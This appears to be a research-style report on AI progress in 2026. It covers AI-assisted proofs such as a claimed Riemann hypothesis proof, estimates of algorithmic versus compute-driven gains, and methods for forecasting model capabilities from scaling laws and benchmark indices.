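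The figure of 4,000 was unusually useful to disclose. When a company announces only its successes, readers cannot tell whether its model solves most problems or one in a thousand. Here the success rate is roughly between 9% and 18%, depending on whether one counts groups or manuscripts. The estimate is rough because several manuscripts may deal with the same problem and some of the results may be partial.

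One of the results settled the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in which the real part of every zero is below some fixed θ less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł, who called the implications "staggering" because most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this one. The model found unexpected connections between known concepts, including techniques that Radziwiłł had helped to develop, whereas mathematicians had long expected a proof to need new concepts. As with AlphaFold 2, even people whose work contributed to the solution had not seen how close it was.

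Outsiders could study the proofs OpenAI released but not the system that wrote them. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* covers researchers' complaints about this. Mathematicians who advise OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

#### The November proof

Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, in a four-page note on his own website. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of the note in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* and describes its timeline, which runs from one of OpenAI's results of 6 October to a proof of a more general hypothesis on 16 November. Alpöge says that he and Claude combined two quite different ideas from a simpler setting, one of them very new. He says he chose where to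 apply them, and Claude then "far outpaced" him.

Judging by the timeline, a method that one company published in October helped a rival's employee solve the most famous problem in mathematics about six weeks later. A slightly weaker result had been public before the proof, roughly as Christiano would expect, but it did not lead people to expect the proof. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis who had examined Claude's August paper for Anthropic, told AFP that he "did not see this coming at all" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle*, 2026). A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a solution in about 2035.

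The proof itself became public within days. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026), Alpöge wrote to Amodei on the Sunday night to ask about announcing the proof, and announced it that Friday. Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" but said he could not bear to wait longer. The date seems to have depended largely on one employee's impatience, and another employee or a firmer chief executive might have waited much longer.

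Outsiders could check the proof without trusting Alpöge or Anthropic because he had written it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof ran to 17 million lines. By that evening, Andrew Sutherland had recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof. The next day, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had accepted the result before any of them understood it, including Alpöge, who said he had not yet mastered all the mathematics involved.

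Far less is public about the models. Anthropic disclosed how it had used Claude in August, including the 31 million tokens (short pieces of text) the model produced. Alpöge described his collaboration with Claude in November. But neither company has explained how it trained the unreleased models behind these results, how large they were or how much compute they took. The proofs are also a poor guide to the models' other abilities. Proof checkers make mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning, so a model may be much better at it than at running a company or designing an experiment.

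### Have rumours replaced results?

The table compares all eight advances. The third column describes what people outside the company recognised before they knew the result.

| Advance | Ingredients public? | Significance recognised? | First public sign of the result | Has the developer published its method? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Yes | By a few researchers | Paper three months before the contest results | Yes, the same year |
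| AlphaGo, 2015–16 | Yes | By some specialists | Announcement over three months after the first match | Yes, with the announcement |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Yes | By a few researchers | Paper two weeks before limited release | Yes, in the paper |
| AlphaFold 2, 2020 | Mostly | By very few | Contest scores seven months before the code | Yes, seven months later |
| OpenAI's o1, 2024 | Mostly | By some researchers | Press reports ten months before release | No, but DeepSeek published a similar one |
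| Olympiad models, 2025 | Partly | By some researchers | Announcements within days of the contest | No |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | No | No | Leak twelve days before the announcement | No |
| Riemann proof, 2026 | The mathematics, mostly; the model's training, no | By hardly anyone | Announcement within a week | The proof, but not the model's training |

The biggest change is in the last column. The developers of the first four systems all published their methods, and the developers of the last four did not. Results have not become as hard to see, because companies now often announce what a model can do before releasing it, whether to attract customers, to impress investors or because their researchers want the credit. An outsider in 2026 can therefore know that a remarkable model exists but have very little idea how it was built.

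Rumours have become a more important sign of coming advances, but they have not replaced results. They were the first public sign of two of the last four advances. Rumours about o1 circulated early but were vague. Those about Mythos were specific, but they came late. Like published precursors, rumours also seem more informative in hindsight than they were at the time.

Rumours may be more useful to competitors than to governments. In September, OpenAI's model solved another famous problem, about the equations that describe how fluids move. Smithsonian Magazine reports that OpenAI decided to attempt the prize problems after hearing rumours, and that two human scientists were already working on the fluid problem. A company with thousands of capable AI agents can act on a rumour immediately by trying the problem itself, whereas a government would first have to find out whether the rumour was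 true.

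## Did the gains come from new ideas or from scale?

Companies have published little since 2023 about how they train their best models, so outsiders have to infer the sources of progress from the models' scores. Those sources affect how much warning outsiders can expect. A new idea often appears in a paper, and a bigger training run needs chips and power that someone can count. But a company can pay experts to write better training examples, or find better settings for its training runs, without anyone outside noticing.

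Researchers compare these improvements by their compute-equivalent gain, f(C). A new method with this gain needs only C/f(C) compute to match what the old method achieves with compute C. Most estimates assume that f grows steadily over time as researchers make discoveries. The main dispute is whether f has instead grown mostly because C has grown.

### Working backwards from past models

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. For each one they had the publication date, the number of parameters N, the amount of training text D, and the error L in predicting the next piece of some standard texts, such as Wikipedia articles. They assumed that better methods act like extra resources, so that a model from year Y behaves as if it had

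N_eff = N · e^(a(Y − Y₀)) parameters and D_eff = D · e^(b(Y − Y₀)) of text

where Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of progress. They put these into a scaling law,

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

and looked for the constants that best fitted the 231 results. If a model from 2020 makes fewer errors than a model with the same N and D would have made in 2015, the formula counts the difference as progress in methods. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so better methods double effective compute every ln 2/(a + b) years.

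The compute needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with an estimated 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of 2 to 6, and says that the training compute of the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

Ho and colleagues calculated that, at this pace, better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as using about 22,000 times more compute would have. Compute itself grew about a millionfold, and they attribute 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to that growth. They got the 22,000 figure by extending a yearly rate over nearly a decade, and they warned that no comparison in their data showed a gain of even 10,000 times.

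The team could not tell from its data whether new methods helped all models equally or helped large ones more. Developers were adopting better methods and bigger budgets at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The team also tried formulas in which the exponents α and β changed over the years, and these fitted almost as well as the one it chose.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, criticised another of the formula's assumptions, that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. In practice some have better methods, and developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, some of the gains from their methods are attributed to data, and the formula underestimates progress in methods.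 It overestimates progress if developers with good methods use less data because they are already ahead. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year could look like 16.5% or 93%, depending on which of these patterns developers followed.

Whitfill's best clue to the direction of the 2024 study's error is the exponent β. Experiments that keep the method fixed put β at about 0.37, which means that doubling the data cuts the data-dependent part of a model's error by 23%. The 2024 study's figure was about 0.04, a cut of less than 3%. If the study underestimated the effect of data, it overestimated the effect of better methods, and its growth rate could be about nine times too high. Correcting the whole estimate by that factor would lengthen the doubling time from 8.4 months to more than six years.

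Whitfill calls this a first-pass figure, and the two exponents could differ for other reasons. Ho's team had attributed the difference to the size of the models in its data. But Anson Ho, one of the study's two lead authors, later called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter. The newsletter also gives a new interval for the study, 1.5 to 64 times a year, calculated from updated data.

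### Two ideas that gain from scale

Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues began with *ablations*, in which they changed one part of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. They tested five kinds of improvement that developers had adopted, including better ways of recording word order and of adjusting the weights. Most of these reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2.

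The gains also overlapped. Together, the improvements made a small modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network that reads a text one piece at a time. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. When the team included rough published figures for improvements it had not tested, such as better data, the total rose to about 76 times, which is nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

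Gundlach's team suspected that the missing progress appeared only in larger models. It trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, the largest with under 30 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each kind. Leaving out the error that no amount of training removes, the LSTM's error fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) and the Transformer's in proportion to C^(−0.093). Setting the two errors equal gives

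f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

so every tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage. This matches the two gains the team measured directly, 7.9 at one level of error and 29 at a lower one. An LSTM needs about a hundred times as much compute to get from the first level to the second, and 100^0.28 is about 3.6. A Transformer without most of the later refinements had almost the same exponent as a modern one, so those refinements helped by about the same factor at every size.

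The other scale-dependent innovation corrected 2020 advice from Kaplan's team at OpenAI, which had told developers to use most of any extra compute for a larger model and relatively little for more text. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed in 2022 that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. By Gundlach's formula, switching to the Chinchilla recipe gains almost nothing at 10¹⁹ FLOP, but makes training 3.7 times as efficient at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is the Gundlach team's figure for compute budgets in 2023. Developers therefore had little chance of noticing the mistake until their training runs were large enough for it to waste much compute.

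The team then extended its curves to the 2023 budget:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain in 2023 |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer, using Kaplan's recipe | 352 |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Everything else the team counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two changes multiply to about 1,300. Because the gains multiply, their share of the total has to be worked out with logarithms:

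log 1,300 / log 3,360 ≈ 0.88

Two ideas account for 88% of the progress the team could reconstruct, and the Transformer alone accounts for 72%. Both ideas needed growing compute budgets to have this effect. A developer that had stayed at 10¹⁶ FLOP might have gained only a factor of 20 from a decade of better methods, less than the factor of 32 it could have expected from better hardware.

#### How reliable is the extrapolation?

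The LSTM experiments stopped at around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the figure of 352 depends on a straight-line trend continuing for another five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% wider or narrower than measured, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, though the two ideas account for most of the gain either way. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930 and the two ideas' share at 89%, so the share seems much more dependable than the total.

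The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and hardly any time doing the same for LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap between the two. But an earlier study of speech also found that Transformers gain more from scale. The team's total is within a factor of 6.5 of the observational study's 22,000, but this is weak support because both numbers are extrapolations. If Whitfill is right about the 22,000, much of the gap that Gundlach's team set out to explain never existed.

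Even if the curves are right, they don't prove that good ideas naturally help large models more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent.

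The result also makes "the rate of algorithmic progress" ambiguous, because the rate depends on which model is the baseline. Gundlach's team imagined a company that trains the same modern Transformer design on a bigger budget every year. Its models get about 63% more efficient each year compared with an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as a simpler Transformer, so against that baseline the rate of progress is zero.

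### How much came from better data?

Gundlach's team trained all its models on the same collection of web pages, so its experiments could not show what better data had contributed. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better data contributed most of the algorithmic gains. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages. They now filter heavily, pay people to write examples, and use AI to generate more. As a result, companies that supply training data have grown large. Surge AI, for example, had revenue of more than a billion dollars.

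In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from newer data and newer model recipes. They took a published recipe and a public collection of text for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the newest helped as much as using 12 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute.

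This seems to conflict with Gundlach's result because the two experiments tested different things. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, is already a Transformer, so their comparison excludes the largest idea in Gundlach's account. Their runs are also too small for the Chinchilla correction to matter. They measured test scores, which depend on whether the training text resembles the tests. One large collection that included patents, legal opinions and computer code did worse than older data, probably because the tests were in ordinary English prose.

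Patel and Han doubt that data is as dominant in the largest models. A small model has limited capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a great deal. A large model can absorb poor text along with good, and strict filtering may leave it with too little to train on. Patel and Han also point out that many changes to model design kept large training runs from breaking down, which let developers use that much compute but did not reduce the amount needed.

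The gains from data and recipe overlapped, as they did in Gundlach's ablations. Together, the newest data and recipe made training about 1.57 times as efficient each year, or 15 times over six years. Multiplying their separate gains of 12 and 3.7 would give 44. The yearly rate is lower than Ho's 2024 estimate and excludes what companies learned in private, including the examples they bought from experts and the text they generated with their own models.

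Generated text can greatly increase measured efficiency. In *distillation*, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. But the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model, and a developer with no strong model to copy would not get this reduction.

### How fast are methods improving now?

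Estimates of the current rate run from about 1.3 to 60 times a year, mostly because people are measuring different things.

Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. His estimate includes gains from better data and post-training. He admits that he might give a different number on another day, but he thinks "several times a year" is fairly safe because several methods give similar results.

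Byrnes gets a much lower number in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* by counting only improvements to the core learning method. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, these have contributed less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He allows a factor of 3 for *mixture-of-experts* designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, 1.5 for five smaller changes combined, and 2 for anything he has missed, which multiply to 9.

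Byrnes describes four other groups of advances. The first lets models work with longer texts, the second makes better use of particular chips, and the third improves the data. The fourth adds abilities such as reasoning or handling images, which he thinks nobody can sensibly express as a gain in efficiency. He accepts that all four matter, but doubts that making better use of chips can keep producing exponential gains, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy.

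Byrnes also suspects that some company estimates count the same progress twice. Amodei guessed in 2025 that methods were improving about fourfold a year. Suppose a company buys more chips, finds that they work less efficiently together, and has engineers fix the problem. If it counts the fix as a better method and all the new chips as extra compute, it counts part of the gain twice. Byrnes concedes that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it.

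Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a program that trains a model as good as GPT-2 for $73. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, roughly 600 times as much. He suggests factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for the core method, 2.5 for better use of the chips and 8 for data, which multiply to 600. The check shows only that his account is possible, since other factors could give the same product.

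Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of running a model that reaches a given test score also fell, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between 2024 and 2025. To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked at models that anyone can download and run. Many firms compete to run these, so prices should stay close to costs. After adjusting for the fall in hardware prices, they were left with a fall of about a factor of 3 a year. Byrnes thinks this figure is right and that distillation explains most of it.

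#### Catching up

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. It estimates how quickly the training compute needed to match an already achieved score falls. For each of a series of scores, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. On the typical line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average of all the lines gave a factor of 57, which he rounded to 60.

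The individual lines ranged from 2 to about 30,000 a year, and one critic took this as proof that the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both, the typical figure stayed at 16 and the average fell to 44. The critic accepted that this part of the objection was wrong.

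Other objections remain. Developers increasingly train their models to do well on popular tests. Newer models also reason for longer before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use. Scher's own guess for the coming year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

| What falls each year | Period | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for a given prediction error | 2012–2023 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
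| Training compute for a given score, using public recipes and data | 2019–2025 | 1.6 |
| Training compute saved by the core method alone, after the Transformer | 2018–2026 | about 1.3 |
| Cost of running a model with a given score, apart from hardware | 2024–2025 | about 3 |
| Training compute to match a score that someone has already reached | 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 |
| Training compute for a given ability, counting everything (a guess) | Recent years | 10 (2 to 50) |

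An invented example shows that several of these can be right at once. A company trains a very large model with 10²⁶ FLOP. A year later, a rival uses that model's answers and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small model that scores just as well. The catch-up rate is a factor of 20, and the small model is also much cheaper to run. But the core learning method has not improved, and nobody has learned how to train the first model with less compute.

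The most relevant rate for warning of a decisive advance is how fast better methods improve the best model. The catch-up rate matters more for how long others take to reach the same ability. None of the estimates measures the first rate directly. That would require training a model with today's budget and last year's methods, which a company has little reason to pay for.

More data would reduce some of the uncertainty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks onto one scale, also produced a very wide range, and had too few models to check whether the gains grow with compute. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four estimates, three for training models and one for running them, and got about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli notes that the sources differ by an order of magnitude.

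The uncertainty also affects how large a jump appears. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year. If better methods multiply that by 3, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and an unexpected 120-fold gain equals 1.8 years of progress at the usual rate. If they multiply it by 10, the same gain equals only 1.2 years.

### How much of this could outsiders see?

Both large ideas in Gundlach's account are public. Google published the Transformer before anyone knew how much it would matter, but staff at rival companies already knew the Chinchilla rules when DeepMind published them.

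Specialists could have discovered early and cheaply that the Transformer gains from scale. Gundlach's final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips of a type that Nvidia introduced in 2017, the year of the Transformer paper. But a university would have had to test both designs at several sizes, then trust that the trends held for models far larger than it could afford to test. Gundlach's team warns that some methods might perform worse than existing ones in small models but better in large ones. A company with a big budget would probably discover those methods first.

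If most progress comes from applying a few public ideas at larger scale, someone who counts chips should be able to anticipate much of it. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) supports that premise with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separates the effect of training compute on scores in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, from the effects of release date and developer. At the top of the range, it attributes 80% to 90% of performance to compute.

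Llama 2 70B, the best performer in the first part of the study period, scored 30%, and GPT-4.5, the best in the last part, scored 85%. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute. By the study's formula, the extra compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. Methods that spread through the whole industry had the same effect as multiplying compute by another 7.5, and OpenAI's own methods added a little. GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's usual standards, which offset some of these gains.

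This result probably overstates the role of scale in the best models of early 2025. The compute figures for secretive companies' models are outside estimates, and the team left out reasoning models, which were already much better than GPT-4.5 at mathematics. When the team added ten of them, including o1, compute explained less of the progress among the best models, although it was still the largest factor.

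Among smaller models, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers needed up to 61 times less compute than others to reach the same score. Microsoft, whose Phi models were trained largely on synthetic text, was among the most efficient. Even within a single company, one model could be about 40 times as efficient as another. Some of this variation is noise, and some probably comes from models that suit the test unusually well. But if even part of it is real, an outsider who knows how much compute a company used and has read every published paper could still badly misjudge the resulting model.

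These private gains come from work that researchers rarely publish in detail. A company may describe a new network design in a paper but leave out which documents it removed from its training data and how it chose thousands of settings. Patel and Han could measure the value of better data because other groups had released whole collections of text, but nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can repeat the experiment with those companies' data.

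The size of the hidden gains also matters to governments that want to monitor large training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and warns that dangerous models may eventually take too little compute for their training to be monitored. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, an equally dangerous one would take about 10²⁵ in two years at the lowest rate and 3 × 10²² at the highest. The smaller run might fit on a cluster that nobody is monitoring. However, the highest rate partly reflects distillation, so it applies mainly once a stronger model is available to copy.

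Gundlach's result is more reassuring about a developer with a small budget and no such model than about large companies, because the largest gains of the past decade were much smaller at small scale. A company that already has a scale-dependent method can keep gaining from it by buying more chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the same history as moderate evidence that limits on research into better methods would achieve little without limits on compute.

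#### After 2023

Gundlach's breakdown covers only pre-training and ends in 2023, before reasoning models. There are signs that the balance has since changed. In 2025 Millidge thought that true algorithmic progress was starting to contribute more, mainly because reinforcement learning had begun to work well on language models. It worked partly because data had helped make the models good enough to solve some problems and earn a reward. Patel and Han say that so many of the gains of the past two years have come from reinforcement learning that the pace of pre-training is no longer the most important question.

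Outsiders also have the least information about post-training. Ho says that companies publish too little about the compute they use for it for anyone to calculate a trend. The only company figure he found was an informal, unexplained estimate by Anthropic of a factor of 3 a year. He also notes that models had recently improved for about a year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Someone tracking only compute would have expected little progress that year.

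The question is even harder to answer for Mythos. Anthropic has not published the model's training compute or described the research behind it, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much of the improvement came from scale.

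## Could trends or forecasters have predicted the jumps?

A forecaster can sometimes predict how good a model will be without knowing where the gains come from. If scores have risen steadily for years, the exact mix of chips, data and ideas behind them matters less, as long as that mix keeps producing gains. AI companies extrapolate from their own small training runs, outside researchers extrapolate from the scores of finished models, and forecasting groups ask people for dates and probabilities.

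### Predicting a large run from small ones

OpenAI's work on GPT-4 is the best-known example of the companies' method. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers trained small models in the same way as GPT-4, none of them with more than a ten-thousandth of its compute. They measured each model's loss, the usual name for prediction error, on some of OpenAI's own computer code, which the models had not seen in training. They then fitted a scaling law of the form

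L(C) = aC^b + c

where b is negative and c is the loss that no amount of compute removes. They made their prediction shortly after the large run began, without using any results from it, and GPT-4's final loss landed almost exactly on the curve.

OpenAI did not publish a, b or c, but invented numbers show how the calculation works.

| Compute, as a share of the large run | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1/100,000,000 | 4.00 (measured) |
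| 1/1,000,000 | 3.00 (measured) |
| 1/10,000 | 2.40 (measured) |
| 1/100 | 2.04 (predicted) |
| 1 | 1.82 (predicted) |

Each run uses 100 times the compute of the one above it. The loss falls by 1.00 and then by 0.60, so the second improvement is 0.6 times the first. If that ratio holds, the next two steps reduce the loss by 0.36 and 0.22. Subtracting the sum of all later improvements from the last run's loss gives a floor of c = 1.50, and b is log 0.6/log 100, or about −0.11.

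The floor makes a big difference. A power law without one, drawn through the last two small runs, would predict a loss of 1.54 for the large run. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page for experimenting with fits to real training runs, warns against leaving out the floor. Small measurement errors also matter more the further the curve is extrapolated. If the third run's loss had been 2.45 instead of 2.40, the prediction would have been 1.98, which is why companies fit their curves to more than three runs.

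Outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that it made the forecast in advance. Marin, an open research project, has since published a predicted loss of 2.252 before training a model with 10²³ FLOP (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). The finished model's loss was lower than predicted.

### Why a predictable loss does not give predictable abilities

Few people care about a model's loss for its own sake, so OpenAI also tried to predict how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in a test called HumanEval. It fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the success rate, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. This worked well for most of the problems, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and the method works only where small models succeed at least occasionally.

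Another of OpenAI's examples is Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model can judge if a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right. Anyone extending the earlier trend would have expected it to fail.

Jason Wei and colleagues had described the problem more generally in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability *emergent* if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' scores. They collected dozens of examples, including arithmetic. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems until their training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models did so until about 10²³. Someone who knew the threshold for one company's models would still have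 gotten the other's wrong.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric creates most of these jumps. Suppose an answer has n parts, a model gets each part right with probability p, and the answer counts only if every part is right. The model's score is then

pⁿ

If a task has ten parts and a model must get them all right, raising its chance of getting each part right from 0.5 to 0.7 moves its score only from 0.1% to 3%. Raising that chance to 0.9 brings the score to 35%, and 0.97 brings it to 74%. The model improves steadily, but its score seems to take off. When the three researchers gave GPT-3 partial credit for arithmetic, its progress looked much smoother. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps came from two all-or-nothing metrics. The researchers could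 also make abilities seem to emerge in image-recognition networks by scoring them more harshly.

Their explanation of the arithmetic results is convincing, but all-or-nothing scoring is often the right way to measure a danger. An attack on a computer network fails if any essential step fails, so an attacker gains very little as p, the chance of completing each step, rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and a great deal as it rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The reply does show that a forecaster can get earlier warning by scoring the steps separately. For example, counting only the two Firefox attacks that Claude Opus 4.6 completed does not show whether its other attempts failed at the first step or the last.

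#### Has prediction improved?

Researchers still disagree about how well anyone can predict test scores from compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by Krajewski and colleagues (2026), finds that a simple power law is enough if developers keep the ratio of training text to model size fixed. But *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that forecasts of task performance have been much noisier and less reliable than forecasts of loss. Part of the disagreement is about how far the forecasts extrapolate and under what conditions. Krajewski's team predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of its small runs, all trained with a consistent recipe. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 extrapolated across at least a 1,000-fold increase in compute.

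Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predict a model's score on a task in two steps. They use the model's size and training data to estimate its loss on the task, then convert that loss into a score. The conversion is difficult because tasks behave differently. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on the rest. The paper trains a neural network to predict the scores instead of choosing a formula, which cuts the average error on 66 tasks from 3.56 percentage points to 1.99.

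Forecasting is hardest when models score zero, because there is no trend to extend. One remedy is to let a model try each problem many times. A small model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will probably score zero on a single try, but researchers can measure its success rate by letting it try 10,000 times. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) treats the number of attempts as a setting that researchers can adjust to make scores more predictable.

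Another remedy is to give the model hints. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, show models part of a worked solution, for example with half the words hidden. They tested this on Delphi, a series of models of twelve sizes, using primary-school maths problems. Without help, models below about 10²² FLOP scored little better than zero. With half the words of each solution visible, even models with a thousandth of that compute scored above 7%. The team found that help and scale act in similar ways, and that a single curve fits both. In its simplest form,

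accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. After fitting the three constants to small models with various amounts of help, the researchers set H to zero and read off the prediction for a large model working alone.

In the best version, a stronger model influenced the small model's choice of each word. Using only models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the team predicted the score of a model with a thousand times more compute to within 3 percentage points of its actual score of 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

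This is a large improvement, and a company could use the method to look for a dangerous ability before paying for the full training run. But the method needs worked solutions or a stronger model, so it is less useful for an ability that nobody has yet. It also needs a series of models trained in the same way, which outsiders rarely have for the leading companies' systems. If a company changes how it trains its models, as OpenAI did with o1, its old curve may no longer apply.

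### Joining many tests into one scale

An outsider without access to a company's small training runs can still extrapolate from the scores of finished models. A single test works poorly for this, because models often go from failing almost every question to answering nearly all of them within a couple of years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Anthropic adapted to measure Mythos, avoids this problem by combining many tests.

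*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains how the index can compare models that have taken different tests. As in Anthropic's version, a model's expected score depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty, so the scores of models that have taken two tests can be used to estimate how much harder one test is than the other. Suppose a model scores 88% on an easy test and 12% on a hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1, the model is 2 units above the easy test and 2 below the hard one, so the tests are 4 units apart. A second model that scores 50% on the hard test must be 2 units better than the first, even if it never took the easy test.

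In the paper, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind fitted all the abilities and difficulties at once, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. The predicted scores depend only on the differences between abilities and difficulties, so the researchers fixed one test's difficulty at zero. Epoch AI has since rescaled the index to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

A single score can't show how a model's ability varies across tasks. Claude models do better on coding tests than their overall ability predicts, and worse on some tests that involve images. Future scores are also hard to interpret in practical terms. The paper's forecast for October 2028 corresponds to tasks that take a person about 17 weeks, but the 95% interval is 2.6 to 30 weeks.

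#### Six points a year, then fourteen

By Epoch AI's measure, reasoning models brought a modest jump in capability and then a lasting increase in the rate of progress. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. The trend line for reasoning models was already about 4.7 points above the other line that month, or roughly nine months of progress at the old rate.

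The increase in speed soon mattered more than the jump. Extending the non-reasoning line to August 2025 gives a score of about 138, but GPT-5 scored 150 that month, almost two years ahead of the line. By contrast, the *Rosetta Stone* paper finds that extending the trend in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's progress. The two analyses probably differ mainly because they fit the earlier trend to different models. In the newer analysis, Epoch AI starts the trend at GPT-4, which it considers the first truly leading model in the data, and this makes earlier progress look slower.

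Epoch AI extends the reasoning line to about 170 points on 1 January 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176, a range equal to almost nine months of progress. In mid-August 2026 the best score was about two points below the line, still at the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had achieved in June. Released models therefore seemed slightly behind the trend in the same month that OpenAI and Anthropic published striking mathematical results from unreleased models.

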